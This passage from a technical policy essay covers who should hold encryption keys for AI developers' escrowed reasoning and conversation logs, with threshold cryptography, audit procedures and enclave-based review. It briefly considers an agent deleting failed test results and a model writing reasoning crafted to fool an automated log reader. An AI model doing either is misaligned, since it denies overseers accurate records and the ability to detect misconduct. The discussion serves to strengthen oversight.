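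But these organisations depend on the companies they examine. As Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers take part voluntarily and set most of the terms, so an evaluator that wants access to the next model may feel pressure to avoid damaging findings about the current one. Banning payments that depend on the result is necessary but not enough, because the auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work.

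If the auditor held the key, this pressure would be weaker, because a developer that dropped its auditor could not take back the auditor's ability to decrypt old entries. But the developer could encrypt all new entries under somebody else's key. It could also withhold the encrypted files, and the private key is useless without them. The auditor should therefore have its own copy of the files or be able to get one from a third party.

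Brundage and colleagues propose several rules to keep auditors independent. Lead auditors should own no direct stake in the company they audit, and other team members should disclose theirs. People should observe a cooling-off period before moving between developers and auditors. Auditing firms should keep audits separate from consulting, and standard contract terms should prevent developers from shopping for the most lenient firm.

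Brundage and colleagues also want auditors not to depend on any one client for a material share of revenue. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor with equal fees from each client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and eleven to stay below 10%. There are few frontier developers, so Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit. They suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay instead, but say the evidence is too thin to recommend any of these. The problem is easier to solve for a key holder, because guarding a key costs little and the cost doesn't depend on what the entries contain. A developer could pay twenty years of fees into a trust at the start and have no further financial hold over the key holder.

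These organisations are small, and more money would not fix that. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, with roughly 21 to 50 of them at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo. A group of twenty may not have anyone whose only job is to guard a key, and attackers have already stolen a less valuable key from METR. Small organisations also close or merge, and the buyer could be another AI developer, so a contract would need to name a successor key holder from the start.

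Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" to keep auditors honest. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. It would be a nonprofit, able to pay staff more than a government does, but a government would have to approve its standards. It could accredit auditors, have a second auditor repeat an audit to check the first auditor's work, impose fines and revoke credentials. To limit capture, several governments could appoint and remove its board members, many of whom would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

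A body that oversees AI auditors could inspect how each holder stores its key and whether every decryption had a proper reason. Oversight bodies can leak too. Former employees of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, gave the accounting firm KPMG confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and in 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and other misconduct. Some contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that would sell or perform these audits, including METR and Apollo, although many of the paper's proposals would restrict them. No such oversight body exists yet for AI, so an auditor who misused a key today would mainly risk a lawsuit and a ruined reputation.

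### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make some outside review compulsory and provides for two kinds of reviewer with different rights. One checks each year whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The other, an independent verification organization licensed by the Department of Commerce, assesses whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are good enough.

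| | Annual compliance auditor | Licensed verification organization |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that must hire one | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
| Access | Timely access to records, staff, systems and other information reasonably necessary for the audit | Much the same, on request and without redactions |
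| Limits the developer may impose | Bans on taking notes, copying, keeping or removing material; review only on the developer's premises | Reasonable security and confidentiality rules, "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |

The verification organization would be in a much stronger position than the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach. It would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, and it would have to describe any material limit on its access. A developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

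Even so, the developer would control access. It would choose and hire the reviewer, keep the records and hand them over when asked. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, describes access "at any time", but the bill requires timely access "upon request". A fine can punish a developer for withholding a log, but it doesn't let the reviewer read it. The developer would also learn which records interested the reviewer and could read them first. An escrowed key would remove that advantage and be consistent with the bill's requirement to provide access.

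Hiring a private reviewer would not keep the material from the government. The Commerce Department's new Under Secretary for AI Security and the Attorney General could both demand the verification organization's full report and supporting materials. If an auditor decrypted users' conversations and kept them as evidence, officials could obtain them without the key. The bill exempts these materials from public freedom-of-information requests, but that doesn't limit what officials do with them. The bill also protects licensed organizations from most lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, which may help recruit auditors but makes them less accountable for bad work.

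The bill had made little visible progress by the autumn. It was introduced as H.R. 9925 on July 23, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and was still listed as pending in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had been pushing for a committee session in September to amend and vote on it, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. Senate Republicans blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

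### A government institute or regulator

A government body could hold the key without depending on a developer's fees or goodwill. It could vet its staff and prosecute those who leak, and it would probably still exist in twenty years. Some governments also have the necessary skills. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, though its American counterpart has far less. If a log entry revealed serious danger, a regulator could act on it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

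But governments have many other uses for a store of private conversations. An official who is given the key to check models for deception could come under pressure to search the logs for a suspect, a journalist's source or a foreign company's plans. A law could forbid such searches, but a later legislature could change it, and users could not withdraw what they had already written.

A government may also have a stake in the disputes that the log could help settle. Lau and colleagues record that in September 2026 alone, the US Justice Department backed OpenAI in a copyright case, while Florida tried to bar the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" and later that month signed an accord on the safety of frontier models with AI executives. A key holder has to apply the same conditions before and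 after such a change. A government institution may also outlast the policy that made it a suitable holder. The US AI Safety Institute, for example, was founded in 2023 and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, with a different emphasis.

### The case against escrow

Many cryptographers would object on principle to any of these parties holding the key. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known statement of their case. Its 15 authors include Green, Blaze and Schneier. They wrote it in response to British and American officials who wanted police to be able to read encrypted messages and phones, two decades after the failed Clipper chip.

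"Keys Under Doormats" argues that giving police access to encrypted data requires someone to keep keys that are extremely sensitive yet always available. Anyone who steals those keys can read everything the police can. Modern messaging systems limit the damage from a theft through forward secrecy, creating a new key for each exchange and discarding it afterwards. Storing keys for the police would undo this. It would also make software more complicated and so more prone to security flaws. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used a wiretapping feature built for the police to listen to 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, for ten months. When the US National Security Agency examined telephone switches built for lawful wiretapping, it found security problems in every one submitted.

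The argument from complexity is much weaker for AI logs. A system that gives police access to encrypted data would have to work secretly in products made by hundreds of thousands of software developers around the world. Encrypting AI logs takes one program at each of a few companies, running on the company's servers, and outsiders can inspect and test it openly. Abelson and colleagues note that many companies already escrow the keys to their own devices, and that it is hard to extend this to the whole world.

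Security engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or divide them among several holders, which slows access. Abelson and colleagues rule this out for the police, who want access quickly, but auditors can usually wait. A week's delay in retrieving the key will rarely cause an inquiry into what an agent did months earlier to fail. In an emergency, the developer can stop the model without anyone opening the log.

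The objection about forward secrecy, however, applies in full. If an auditor can open a log in twenty years, so can a thief who has the auditor's key. Changing keys regularly limits how much each theft exposes, but every old key must still be kept safe. The theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, another of Abelson and colleagues' examples, damaged many agencies at once because they all relied on one insecure institution. A single key holder serving every AI developer would create the same risk.

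Abelson and colleagues also warn that a third party who can read an authenticated message can forge one. A key holder who recovers an entry key can likewise forge an entry, but the forgery would not match the hashes that the developer had already published.

The hardest part of the comparison is whose data it is. Abelson and colleagues were defending private citizens, who had not agreed to escrow and whose messages nobody else could read. An AI developer is a company that can agree to the arrangement, and governments routinely inspect companies' records. When the developer's agents work on its own code, their reasoning logs contain few words from outsiders, so the privacy objection is weak. These logs also matter most for detecting an agent that works against its own developer.

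Conversations with customers are different because they contain the words of users who have not agreed to escrow. Whether escrow harms these users depends on what would otherwise happen to the text. Escrow reduces the number of people who can read a conversation if the encrypted copy replaces a readable one that the developer would have kept for years, but it prolongs the life of a conversation that the developer would have deleted after a month. It would be worst for customers who were promised that nothing would be retained. A sensible developer would start with its internal agents, add customers' conversations only where the encrypted log replaces a readable one, and leave out any that it promised not to keep.

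### A neutral custodian or a court

The holder could also be a custodian with no stake in AI, such as a bank, a national archive or a specialist escrow company. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, already requires domain-name registries by contract to encrypt copies of their registration data with an escrow agent's public key and deposit them with that agent. Another operator can then take over if a registry fails.

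A custodian needs to keep a key safe and follow written instructions, and it may do both better than an AI auditor. But its staff might lack the judgement to recognise that a request for ten million entries was far too broad, or that an official-looking authorisation was false. A custodian may be more useful for storing the encrypted files. Reasoning text takes up little space, so a custodian could store a daily copy while an auditor held the key. Neither could then read anything alone, and the developer could not block an audit by withholding the files.

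Courts, by contrast, are used to judging whether to open sealed material. They hear both sides, give reasons and allow appeals. They also outlast companies. But they act only when someone brings a case, and few have staff who could look after an encryption key for decades. In August 2025 the US federal judiciary acknowledged attacks on its electronic filing system, which contains sealed documents.

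Courts also compel disclosure for reasons unrelated to safety. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including logs of conversations that users had deleted. The order came in a copyright suit brought by the *New York Times* and others. The duty to preserve new conversations ended in late September. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, noting that users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

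If an outsider had held the only key to those conversations, OpenAI could have said truthfully that it was unable to read them, but the court might still have ordered it to produce them. In American civil cases, parties must produce relevant documents in their "possession, custody, or control", and courts often treat a contractual right to obtain a document as control. A developer whose contract entitled it to request decrypted entries could therefore have to produce the whole log. If the contract gave no such right, the plaintiffs' lawyers could subpoena the key holder instead. The holder might resist less than OpenAI did, because the fight would be expensive and the conversations would not belong to its own customers.

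Only a law can reliably keep such records out of unrelated cases. US law protects cockpit voice recordings, which capture pilots' conversations so that investigators can find out why an aircraft crashed. The National Transportation Safety Board is forbidden to release the recordings and publishes a transcript of only the parts it considers relevant. People suing over a crash can get more only if a judge reviews the material privately and finds it necessary for a fair trial, and the judge must restrict its use. The Federal Aviation Administration's rules also bar it from using the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences, which makes it easier for pilots to accept being recorded.

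Recordings have leaked in other countries despite similar protections. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew a plane into the French Alps. Within two days, the *New York Times* had cited an unnamed official as saying that the recording showed one pilot locked out of the cockpit, and a French prosecutor then described the recording at a press conference. In 2011, a French author published a transcript from the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 before investigators had finished. Encryption probably would not have prevented these disclosures, because the material came from investigations that had already opened the recordings.

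An AI log would need the same kind of legal protection, including a rule that auditors publish relevant excerpts rather than whole conversations. It would also need a limit on how many people see an opened entry. No comparable American law covers AI logs, so for now a key holder would have to rely on a contract. A contract between two companies can't stop a court from ordering disclosure.

### Several holders together

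Each type of holder has a different weakness, so it makes sense to require several of them to cooperate.

| Test | Developer | Auditor it pays | Government body | Custodian or court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from the developer | None | Weak while the developer controls fees and access | Good, but political | Good |
| Keeping a secret | Good, with a commercial motive | Doubtful in a small organisation | Mixed record | Good for a specialist, less so for a court |
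| Resistance to outside orders | Poor | Poor | Poor, since the state is the holder | Poor without a protective law |
| Technical skill | High | High | High in a few countries | Enough to guard a key |
| Likely lifespan | Uncertain | Short | Long, though policy changes | Long |
| Answerability for misuse | Mostly to itself | To its clients and the courts | To legislators and the courts | To the courts |

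A threshold scheme divides a key so that a set number of holders must act together to use it. A dishonest official or a bribed auditor could not open the log alone, and auditors could still read it if one organisation closed, as long as enough holders remained. Requiring every holder to take part is risky. The International Association for Cryptologic Research needed all three of its trustees to decrypt the results of a 2025 election, and had to rerun it after one lost their part of the key.

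Adding holders helps only if they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Three auditors paid by one developer have the same conflict of interest, and three institutions in Washington can all receive the same court order. A better group might be an AI auditor, a commercial custodian and a data protection authority, with at least two of them in different countries. The data protection authority would represent users, which the other holders don't. Decryption should not require a share held by the developer, since that would let it block any investigation of itself.

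Joint holding makes each request slower, and each holder may assume that another has checked it properly. Every holder should therefore have to record its own reasons for agreeing. The table also shows that every type of holder does poorly against outside orders, a problem that a group in one country cannot solve. If the holders are spread across several countries, no single court can compel enough of them to use the key, but a legitimate investigation then has to satisfy the law in more than one country.

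## Splitting the key and opening a log entry

The basic mathematics of dividing a key among several holders dates from 1979 and fits on a page. It does not determine where to combine the shares or how many to require. The holders also need a procedure for opening entries, because dividing the key gives little protection if they approve every request that looks official.

### Shamir's secret sharing

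*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their papers in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. They would need 462 padlocks and 252 keys per scientist, whereas Shamir's solution requires each scientist to hold only one number.

The simplest case uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. In the toy version of ML-KEM, the private key was 5 and all arithmetic was modulo 97. To share that key among three holders so that any two can recover it, choose a random number, say 40, and use the line

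q(x) = 5 + 40x (mod 97).

The holders get the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 45, 85 and 28. The key is the value at x = 0. Holders 1 and 2 can extend the line back to it by computing 2 × 45 − 85 = 5. Holders 2 and 3 compute 3 × 85 − 2 × 28 = 199, which also leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 97.

Holder 1 alone knows only that the line passes through 45 at x = 1. A key of 6 would fit with a slope of 39, a key of 7 with a slope of 38, and so on through all 97 possible keys, each equally likely. More computing power, even from a quantum computer, or a mathematical breakthrough therefore can't weaken this part of the design.

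Requiring three holders turns the line into a parabola, with a second random number multiplying x². Each further holder required adds another term. Each share is the same length as the secret, however many holders there are. Software can regenerate an ML-KEM private key from a 64-byte seed, so if the seed is split instead of the key, each holder would have to guard only 64 bytes.

The basic scheme does not detect false shares. If holder 2 submits 84 instead of 85, the result is 6, which doesn't open the log entry or show which holder was at fault. More elaborate versions publish check values that let anyone test a share.

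### Three ways to use the shares

The holders can combine their shares in one device that rebuilds the private key. Shamir imagined a company whose cheque-signing machine accepts any three executives' magnetic cards, makes a temporary copy of the signing key, and then destroys it. The machine contains no secrets between uses, so Shamir saw no need to protect it against inspection. But it holds the whole key during use, and a machine that someone had altered could keep a copy. Anyone with that copy of an AI log's key could read every entry encrypted under it, including those the holders had never agreed to open. The holders would have to check the device before each use, keep it off every network and probably meet in person. The method works with any cipher and needs no new cryptography.

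With threshold decryption, nobody assembles the key. Each holder applies their share to the encrypted entry and sends back a partial answer, and these combine into the decrypted result. *Threshold Cryptosystems Based on Factoring* (Katz and Yung, 2002) showed how to do this by dividing the two secret primes among the holders.

The Blum–Goldwasser example shows the idea. To step back from the final state, 202, to the state before it, the key holder can raise 202 to the power (N − p − q + 5)/8, which is 28 for the primes 11 and 23. The holders can split this exponent by addition, for instance into 10, 5 and 13. They compute:

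- 202¹⁰ modulo 253 is 78.
- 202⁵ modulo 253 is 210.
- 202¹³ modulo 253 is 163.

Anyone can multiply the three answers modulo 253 to get 31, the correct earlier state, and no holder has revealed their exponent. In the real scheme, the shares are random numbers much larger than the primes, and a public remainder brings their total to the secret exponent.

Katz and Yung use this exponent for signatures and a similar one for Goldwasser and Micali's encryption. They do not cover Blum–Goldwasser, which would be a poor choice here. Whoever multiplies the answers gets a square root of a number that an attacker may have chosen, which can reveal the primes. Blum–Goldwasser would also take one round of messages for every squaring, unless someone who knew the primes had prepared a single exponent to cover them all.

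The example needs all three holders, but Katz and Yung describe two ways to manage with fewer. In the first, which they adapt from Tal Rabin, the holders also have shares of each other's shares, and if one holder fails to answer, the rest publicly reconstruct that holder's share. An anonymous referee pointed out that an attacker who could not break into any holder's computer might still disconnect the holders one by one and assemble the whole key from the published shares. The second method uses a polynomial like Shamir's and avoids this weakness. Holders may also send false answers, and Katz and Yung had to correct an error in their own description of how to deal with them.

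Both approaches need a safe way to create the key. If one machine generates it and hands out the shares, that machine initially has the whole key. Holders can avoid this by generating the key jointly. Katz and Yung's method makes joint generation more efficient than earlier factoring-based methods did.

A third approach has no overall private key. Each holder creates an ordinary key pair. For every log entry, the developer's server splits the 32-byte entry key with Shamir's method and encrypts each share under a different holder's public key. With three holders and ML-KEM-1024, this adds about 4,850 bytes to each entry, compared with about 1,600 for a single holder, so a 20,000-byte chain of thought grows by about a quarter. To open an entry, two holders decrypt their shares of that entry's key and send them to the auditor.

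The developer's server makes the shares, which is a weakness because it could make them inconsistent, so that holders 1 and 2 recover one key and holders 2 and 3 another. AES-GCM allows a file to decrypt correctly under two different keys, so a dishonest developer could prepare an entry that gives different text to different pairs of holders. The server can prevent disputes over which key is correct by storing a hash of the entry key in the committed log, since only one key will match it.

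| | Rebuild the key in a device | Threshold decryption | Split each entry key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra storage per entry | None | Little or none | About 3,200 bytes with three holders |
| What the holders do | Meet at a trusted device | Each answer for every entry | Each decrypt a share for every entry |
| Post-quantum version | Available now, with standard ML-KEM | Research designs | Available now, with standard ML-KEM |
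| Main weak point | The device has the whole key while it works | Complex new software | The developer's server makes the shares |

For reasoning text, splitting each entry key looks like the best choice today. It uses only standard parts, each holder can generate and guard a key without trusting anyone else's equipment, and no machine ever has a key to the whole log. The extra storage matters only for very short entries. The other drawback is that after a holder leaves, old entries still contain shares encrypted to that holder's key.

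### Post-quantum threshold decryption

Lattice decryption looks easy to divide among holders. In the toy version of ML-KEM, decrypting the pair (81, 67) started by multiplying 81 by the private key, 5, to get 17 modulo 97. Holder 1 can instead multiply 81 by their share, 45, to get 56, and holder 2 can multiply it by theirs, 85, to get 95. Combining these results as before gives 2 × 56 − 95 = 17, so the holders can decrypt without rebuilding the private key.

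But 81 is public, so anyone who sees the 56 can divide by 81 and learn that holder 1's share is 45. Real keys have more unknowns, but a few partial answers would still reveal a share. With ML-KEM-1024, a share has 1,024 unknowns and each answer would give 256 equations, so four answers would be enough. Holders therefore have to add random errors to their answers, large enough to hide the shares but small enough that the total still shows which bit the server sent. ML-KEM's protection against tampering also makes splitting the key harder, because it repeats the encryption using the decrypted secret, and the holders would have to do this jointly without any of them seeing the secret.

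Researchers have found solutions, but most have drawbacks. In an abstract posted by the cryptographers' association IACR (2025), Valerio Cini, Russell Lai and Ivy Woo write that some existing lattice designs need partial answers that get much longer as the number of holders grows, while others have security proofs only against a weakened attacker.

NIST, the US standards agency, is collecting candidate schemes for splitting a key among several holders. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) asks for schemes whose results are interchangeable with those of the ordinary, single-key version. That would suit a log well, since the developer's server could encrypt with standard software even though several holders would decrypt. NIST had received 60 preliminary submissions by October 2026. About two-thirds concern digital signatures, and only seven list public-key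 encryption among their categories. One of the seven, THQC, splits decryption for HQC, NIST's backup for ML-KEM.

Another, Amber, is a lattice scheme that resists chosen-ciphertext attacks and avoids the heaviest techniques. *Amber Preview* (Lapiha 2026) announced it in February, when the team was still looking for someone to implement it. As of the October talks, NIST had not confirmed deadlines for full submissions, and in its call it promises a report on what it collects, not a standard. A developer that starts logging in 2027 should not plan on having a standard for post-quantum threshold decryption.

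### The IACR election

In 2025 the IACR, whose members include many of the people who invented these methods, could not decrypt the results of its own election. The association has elected its board with an online voting system called Helios every year since 2010, according to *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026). Three trustees each held part of the key to the results, and all three had to take part so that no two could collude to decide the outcome or read individual votes. After a month of voting, one trustee, Moti Yung, who co-wrote the 2002 paper on threshold decryption, had lost his private key. The association's statement, which Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) quotes, called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

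The cryptography was not at fault. heise online's *WTF* points out that the IACR had treated collusion as a much greater risk than locking itself out. The IACR voided the election for seven posts and started again with a rule that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the results. It also promised a set procedure for looking after the keys. Yung resigned as trustee, and NDTV reported that Michel Abdalla would replace him for the new vote, from November 21 to December 20.

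The new rule lets two trustees collude, which the old rule was designed to prevent. It was still a sensible trade. The IACR's members could vote again after a key was lost, but nobody can recreate a model's original log, so a log needs more protection against lost keys than an election does.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing their share and a 5% chance of having it stolen, independently of the other holders. With a two-of-three rule, the log becomes unusable if at least two holders lose their shares. The chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.7125%, and the chance that all three do is 0.0125%, for a total of 0.725%. The chance that a thief gets enough shares to read the log is also 0.725%.

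| Shares needed | Chance the log is unusable | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| Three of three | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| Two of three | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| Three of five | 0.116% | 0.116% |
| Four of five | 2.26% | 0.003% |

Shamir recommended n = 2k − 1 shares for a threshold of k, which includes two of three and three of five. The log then stays readable if k − 1 shares are lost and secret if k − 1 are stolen. A log of customers' medical questions might justify four of five, which makes a breach much less likely than losing access to the log. For a developer's internal agents, three of five seems better because an unreadable log could hide a serious incident.

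The threshold also determines who can block an opening. In a three-of-five group, any three holders can open an entry or block one by refusing. Shamir noted that a more important member can have several shares. Giving a data protection authority a veto would take a different arrangement, requiring its share and those of any two of three other holders. But if the authority has the same 5% chance of losing its share, the log has a 5.7% chance of becoming unusable, slightly more than if one holder had the whole key.

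All these figures assume that holders fail independently, but real holders often don't. Suppose five holders keep their shares in the same model of security device, and there is a 1% chance of a flaw that exposes all of them. The chance of a breach under a three-of-five rule rises from 0.116% to about 1.1%. Switching to a four-of-seven rule with the same device would reduce it only to about 1.0%, because the shared flaw accounts for nearly all the risk. Giving some of the five holders a different device would help far more.

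A shared jurisdiction has the same effect, because one court order can reach every holder in the country. In a three-of-five group, therefore, no more than two holders should share a country, a supplier or a main source of funds. In a two-of-three group, no two holders should share any of these.

The risk of losing access to the log also grows over time. If each holder has a 5% chance per year of losing their share and nobody replaces lost shares, each has a 40% chance of losing theirs within ten years. A log that needs two of three shares then has about a 35% chance of becoming unusable, compared with 32% for one that needs three of five. Holders should regularly test that their shares still work, for example by opening a dummy entry.

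### From request to deletion

Suppose a coding agent at an AI developer deletes failed test results on March 14, and nobody notices until June. An auditor wants to know whether the agent deleted them by accident. The time, model version and sequence number of each log entry are readable, so the auditor can identify the agent's entries from that hour without seeing their contents. The auditor then requests access to entries 88,410 to 88,460, describing the incident and what they expect the entries to show.

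Each holder decides separately whether the auditor's grounds justify opening the requested entries. Holders should refuse broad requests, such as one for everything the agent wrote in March, because the auditor can request more entries later. They can also tell the developer about the request and let it raise concerns about trade secrets. This warning is less risky than it would be in an ordinary investigation, because the developer has already committed to the entries and can no longer change them undetected.

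Before releasing anything, the holders check that the encrypted entries match the hashes the developer published in March. This stops the developer from substituting other entries and a thief from using the holders to decrypt made-up ones. It does not help if the developer's original log contained a made-up entry, so the cipher still has to resist chosen-ciphertext attacks.

The holders then release the keys to these 51 entries only. The keys total 1,632 bytes. Each holder encrypts their shares to the auditor, so nobody who intercepts the messages can combine the shares. If one holder handed over a long-term private key to save time, the auditor would permanently have that holder's share of the key to every entry in the log.

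The auditor reads the entries on a machine with no network connection, ideally on the premises of one of the holders. If an entry refers to a plan the agent made two days earlier, the auditor files a second request for the earlier entries. This is slower than browsing the log, but it keeps the holders aware of how far the inquiry has spread.

After the audit, the auditor keeps the passages that support the findings and deletes the rest, along with the entry keys. No one can prove that every copy of a file is gone, which is the main reason to keep the decrypted text on the holders' premises. The encrypted entries stay in the log, and the holders can open them again if someone disputes the findings.

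### Recording every decryption

The public should be able to learn that log entries were opened, who asked for this, how many entries were covered and which key holders agreed. The public record need not include any text from the entries. If publicity would harm an inquiry, the holders can publish a hash of the request immediately and the request itself later.

Decryption leaves no trace on an encrypted file, so nobody can tell from the stored log whether someone has opened an entry. Accountable decryption ensures that using the key always leaves evidence. Each holder could keep their private key in a device that releases a share only after receiving proof that the request is already in a public register. The proof can be the same kind of short chain of hashes that shows an entry belongs to the log. Users and journalists could then count the openings instead of relying on the holders' annual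 reports.

This works only while the number of dishonest or compromised holders stays below the threshold. In a two-of-three group, one holder who bypasses the register can't read the log alone, but two holders together, or a thief with two stolen keys, can read whatever they like and leave no record. So although an empty register is good evidence that no single holder has misused their position, it is weak evidence that nobody has read the log.

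### Searching an encrypted log

Auditors often won't know which entries to request. Opening every entry to find out, or letting the developer choose, would defeat the purpose of the log. Waters, Balfanz and colleagues built a database log that an investigator can search for approved keywords without decrypting the other entries (*Building an Encrypted and Searchable Audit Log*, 2004).

Their method uses identity-based encryption, in which any piece of text can serve as a public key. Someone with a master secret, whom Waters and colleagues call the audit escrow agent, can compute the matching private key. For each log entry, the server picks keywords such as "user: Alice Smith" and uses each one as a public key to encrypt a fixed marker followed by the entry key. An investigator who wants Smith's entries asks the escrow agent for the private key that matches "user: Alice Smith" and tries it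 on every entry. If the result begins with the marker, the entry matches, and the rest of the result is the entry key. Otherwise the result is random, and the investigator learns nothing about which keywords the entry does have.

Waters and colleagues first considered a faster version with symmetric keys, but the server would have needed a secret that could also search and decrypt the log entries. In an AI log, the developer could use that secret to read every entry. With identity-based encryption, the server stores only public values.

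On a 2.8 GHz Pentium 4, adding a new keyword took 180 milliseconds, repeating an earlier one took 5 milliseconds, and searching took 81 milliseconds per entry. Searching a million entries would have taken about 22 hours. Current processors are much faster, and the search can be split among several of them. Waters and colleagues also describe an index that covers a whole block of entries, so each block needs only one slow calculation.

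They suggest a variant that separates finding entries from reading them. The server encrypts only the marker under each keyword and encrypts the entry key separately to the escrow agent. A search then shows which entries match, and the investigator has to return to the agent to have them opened. AI logs should use this variant because it gives the holders a chance to refuse when a keyword matches 40,000 entries instead of 40. It also limits the damage if a thief uses a quantum computer to break the elliptic-curve mathematics behind the keywords. The thief would learn the keywords but not the entry keys, which the original version would also expose.

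A keyword key doesn't expire, so an investigator could keep using it on new entries. *Time-scoped searching of encrypted audit logs* (Davis, Monrose and Reiter, 2004) describes a scheme that limits each search to approved keywords within set periods and guarantees the investigator complete results.

The larger problem is that the server has to choose the keywords when it writes the entry. This works well for facts such as which agent acted, which tool it used and which files it changed, but badly for reasoning, because a plan to mislead a user need not contain the word "mislead". A developer could have a classifier label each entry by topic, but auditors would then depend on the developer's classifier to find cases it might have missed.

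### Letting agreed code read the log

A program can search a log for things that keywords can't identify, as long as both sides control what it reports. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes one way to do this. The auditor receives fake data with the same structure as the real log and uses it to write a program. The AI company reviews the program, runs it on the real data, and lets the auditor download the result. The auditor never sees the log, and the company can refuse any question.

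A 2026 design called an auditor in a box uses a language model to do the reading. The two sides sign a plan that sets out the inputs, the prompts and code to run, and the permitted outputs. A model with public weights then carries out the plan inside a trusted execution environment, which is protected hardware that can prove which code it runs. In one proposed use, a developer keeps customers' conversations encrypted under a key that only the protected machine has, and the machine answers agreed questions about them. If a simple program limits the output to yes or no, each run can release at most one bit, whatever the model does. One question a week would release at most 52 bits a year, but the total grows with every question, so someone has to count them.

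The model may flag something harmless, so the accused side can appeal by supplying more context or proposing a further question. The machine evaluates either under the same rules. A public ledger records failed appeals, which exposes anyone who keeps rewording the evidence until it passes. A prototype runs example plans from start to finish on real protected hardware, but its developers were still looking for people to try it on real problems.

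Because the reading model's weights are public, either side can test text on a copy until it finds some that fools the model. The risk is greater with AI logs because the model under investigation wrote the text. A model that had learned how auditors read its logs could produce reasoning that leads the reading model to judge it harmless. Comparing answers from several different reading models would make this harder, but auditors should still open a random sample of the entries that the software cleared.

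In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) measured the overhead of similar privacy for a different task. They ran safety benchmarks on a model inside protected hardware, which hid the model's weights from the auditor and the test questions from the developer. The hardware then signed a statement for a public log, linking the result to that exact model and test. A user could later check that the model answering them was the one tested.

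Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. It scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on an ordinary GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same kind of processor without protection and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. (The ratio of 21.7 that Schnabl and colleagues report is for the unprotected processor.)

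Reading one day's log of a billion tokens would cost about $58,000 in the enclave, compared with $1,200 on the GPU, mostly because Nitro Enclaves can't use a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected protected GPUs to bring the cost down to as little as five times the GPU figure, or $6,000 a day. Others have measured a 20% slowdown on NVIDIA's H100, which suggests that the overhead could be much lower.

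With an encrypted log, the holders would release entry keys to the protected machine instead of to a person. In the June inquiry, the machine could read all 200,000 entries from the week of the deletion and return only the entry numbers of those that mention removing test results. The auditor would then ask the holders to open perhaps forty of them in the ordinary way.

The holders would be trusting the hardware with 200,000 entries at once, and researchers have repeatedly broken such hardware. Schnabl and colleagues note that running an audit on several makers' hardware gives a more trustworthy result, because a single sound machine can expose a false result. But it also makes the data less safe, since everything leaks if any of the machines is broken. A leak of logs is permanent, while an auditor can recheck a doubtful answer, so it is better to use one machine in a place the holders control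 and give it only the entries needed to answer the question.

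## Replacing, retiring and destroying keys

A log that runs for years should not depend on one key pair. If the key holder creates a new pair at regular intervals and gives the developer each new public key, someone who steals one private key can read only the entries from that key's period. Changing keys does not protect entries that have already been copied, because the copies stay encrypted under the old key and anyone with the old private key can read them.

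The traditional reason for changing a key is that breaking it is infeasible rather than impossible, and the longer it stays in use, the longer attackers have to try (Huston, 2026, *Rolling the Root Key*). For a log encrypted with a modern cipher, theft of the key is the bigger worry, because breaking into a system to get the key may take less time and money than attacking the cipher (Barker and Barker, 2025, *Recommendation for Key Management*).

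### How long to use each key

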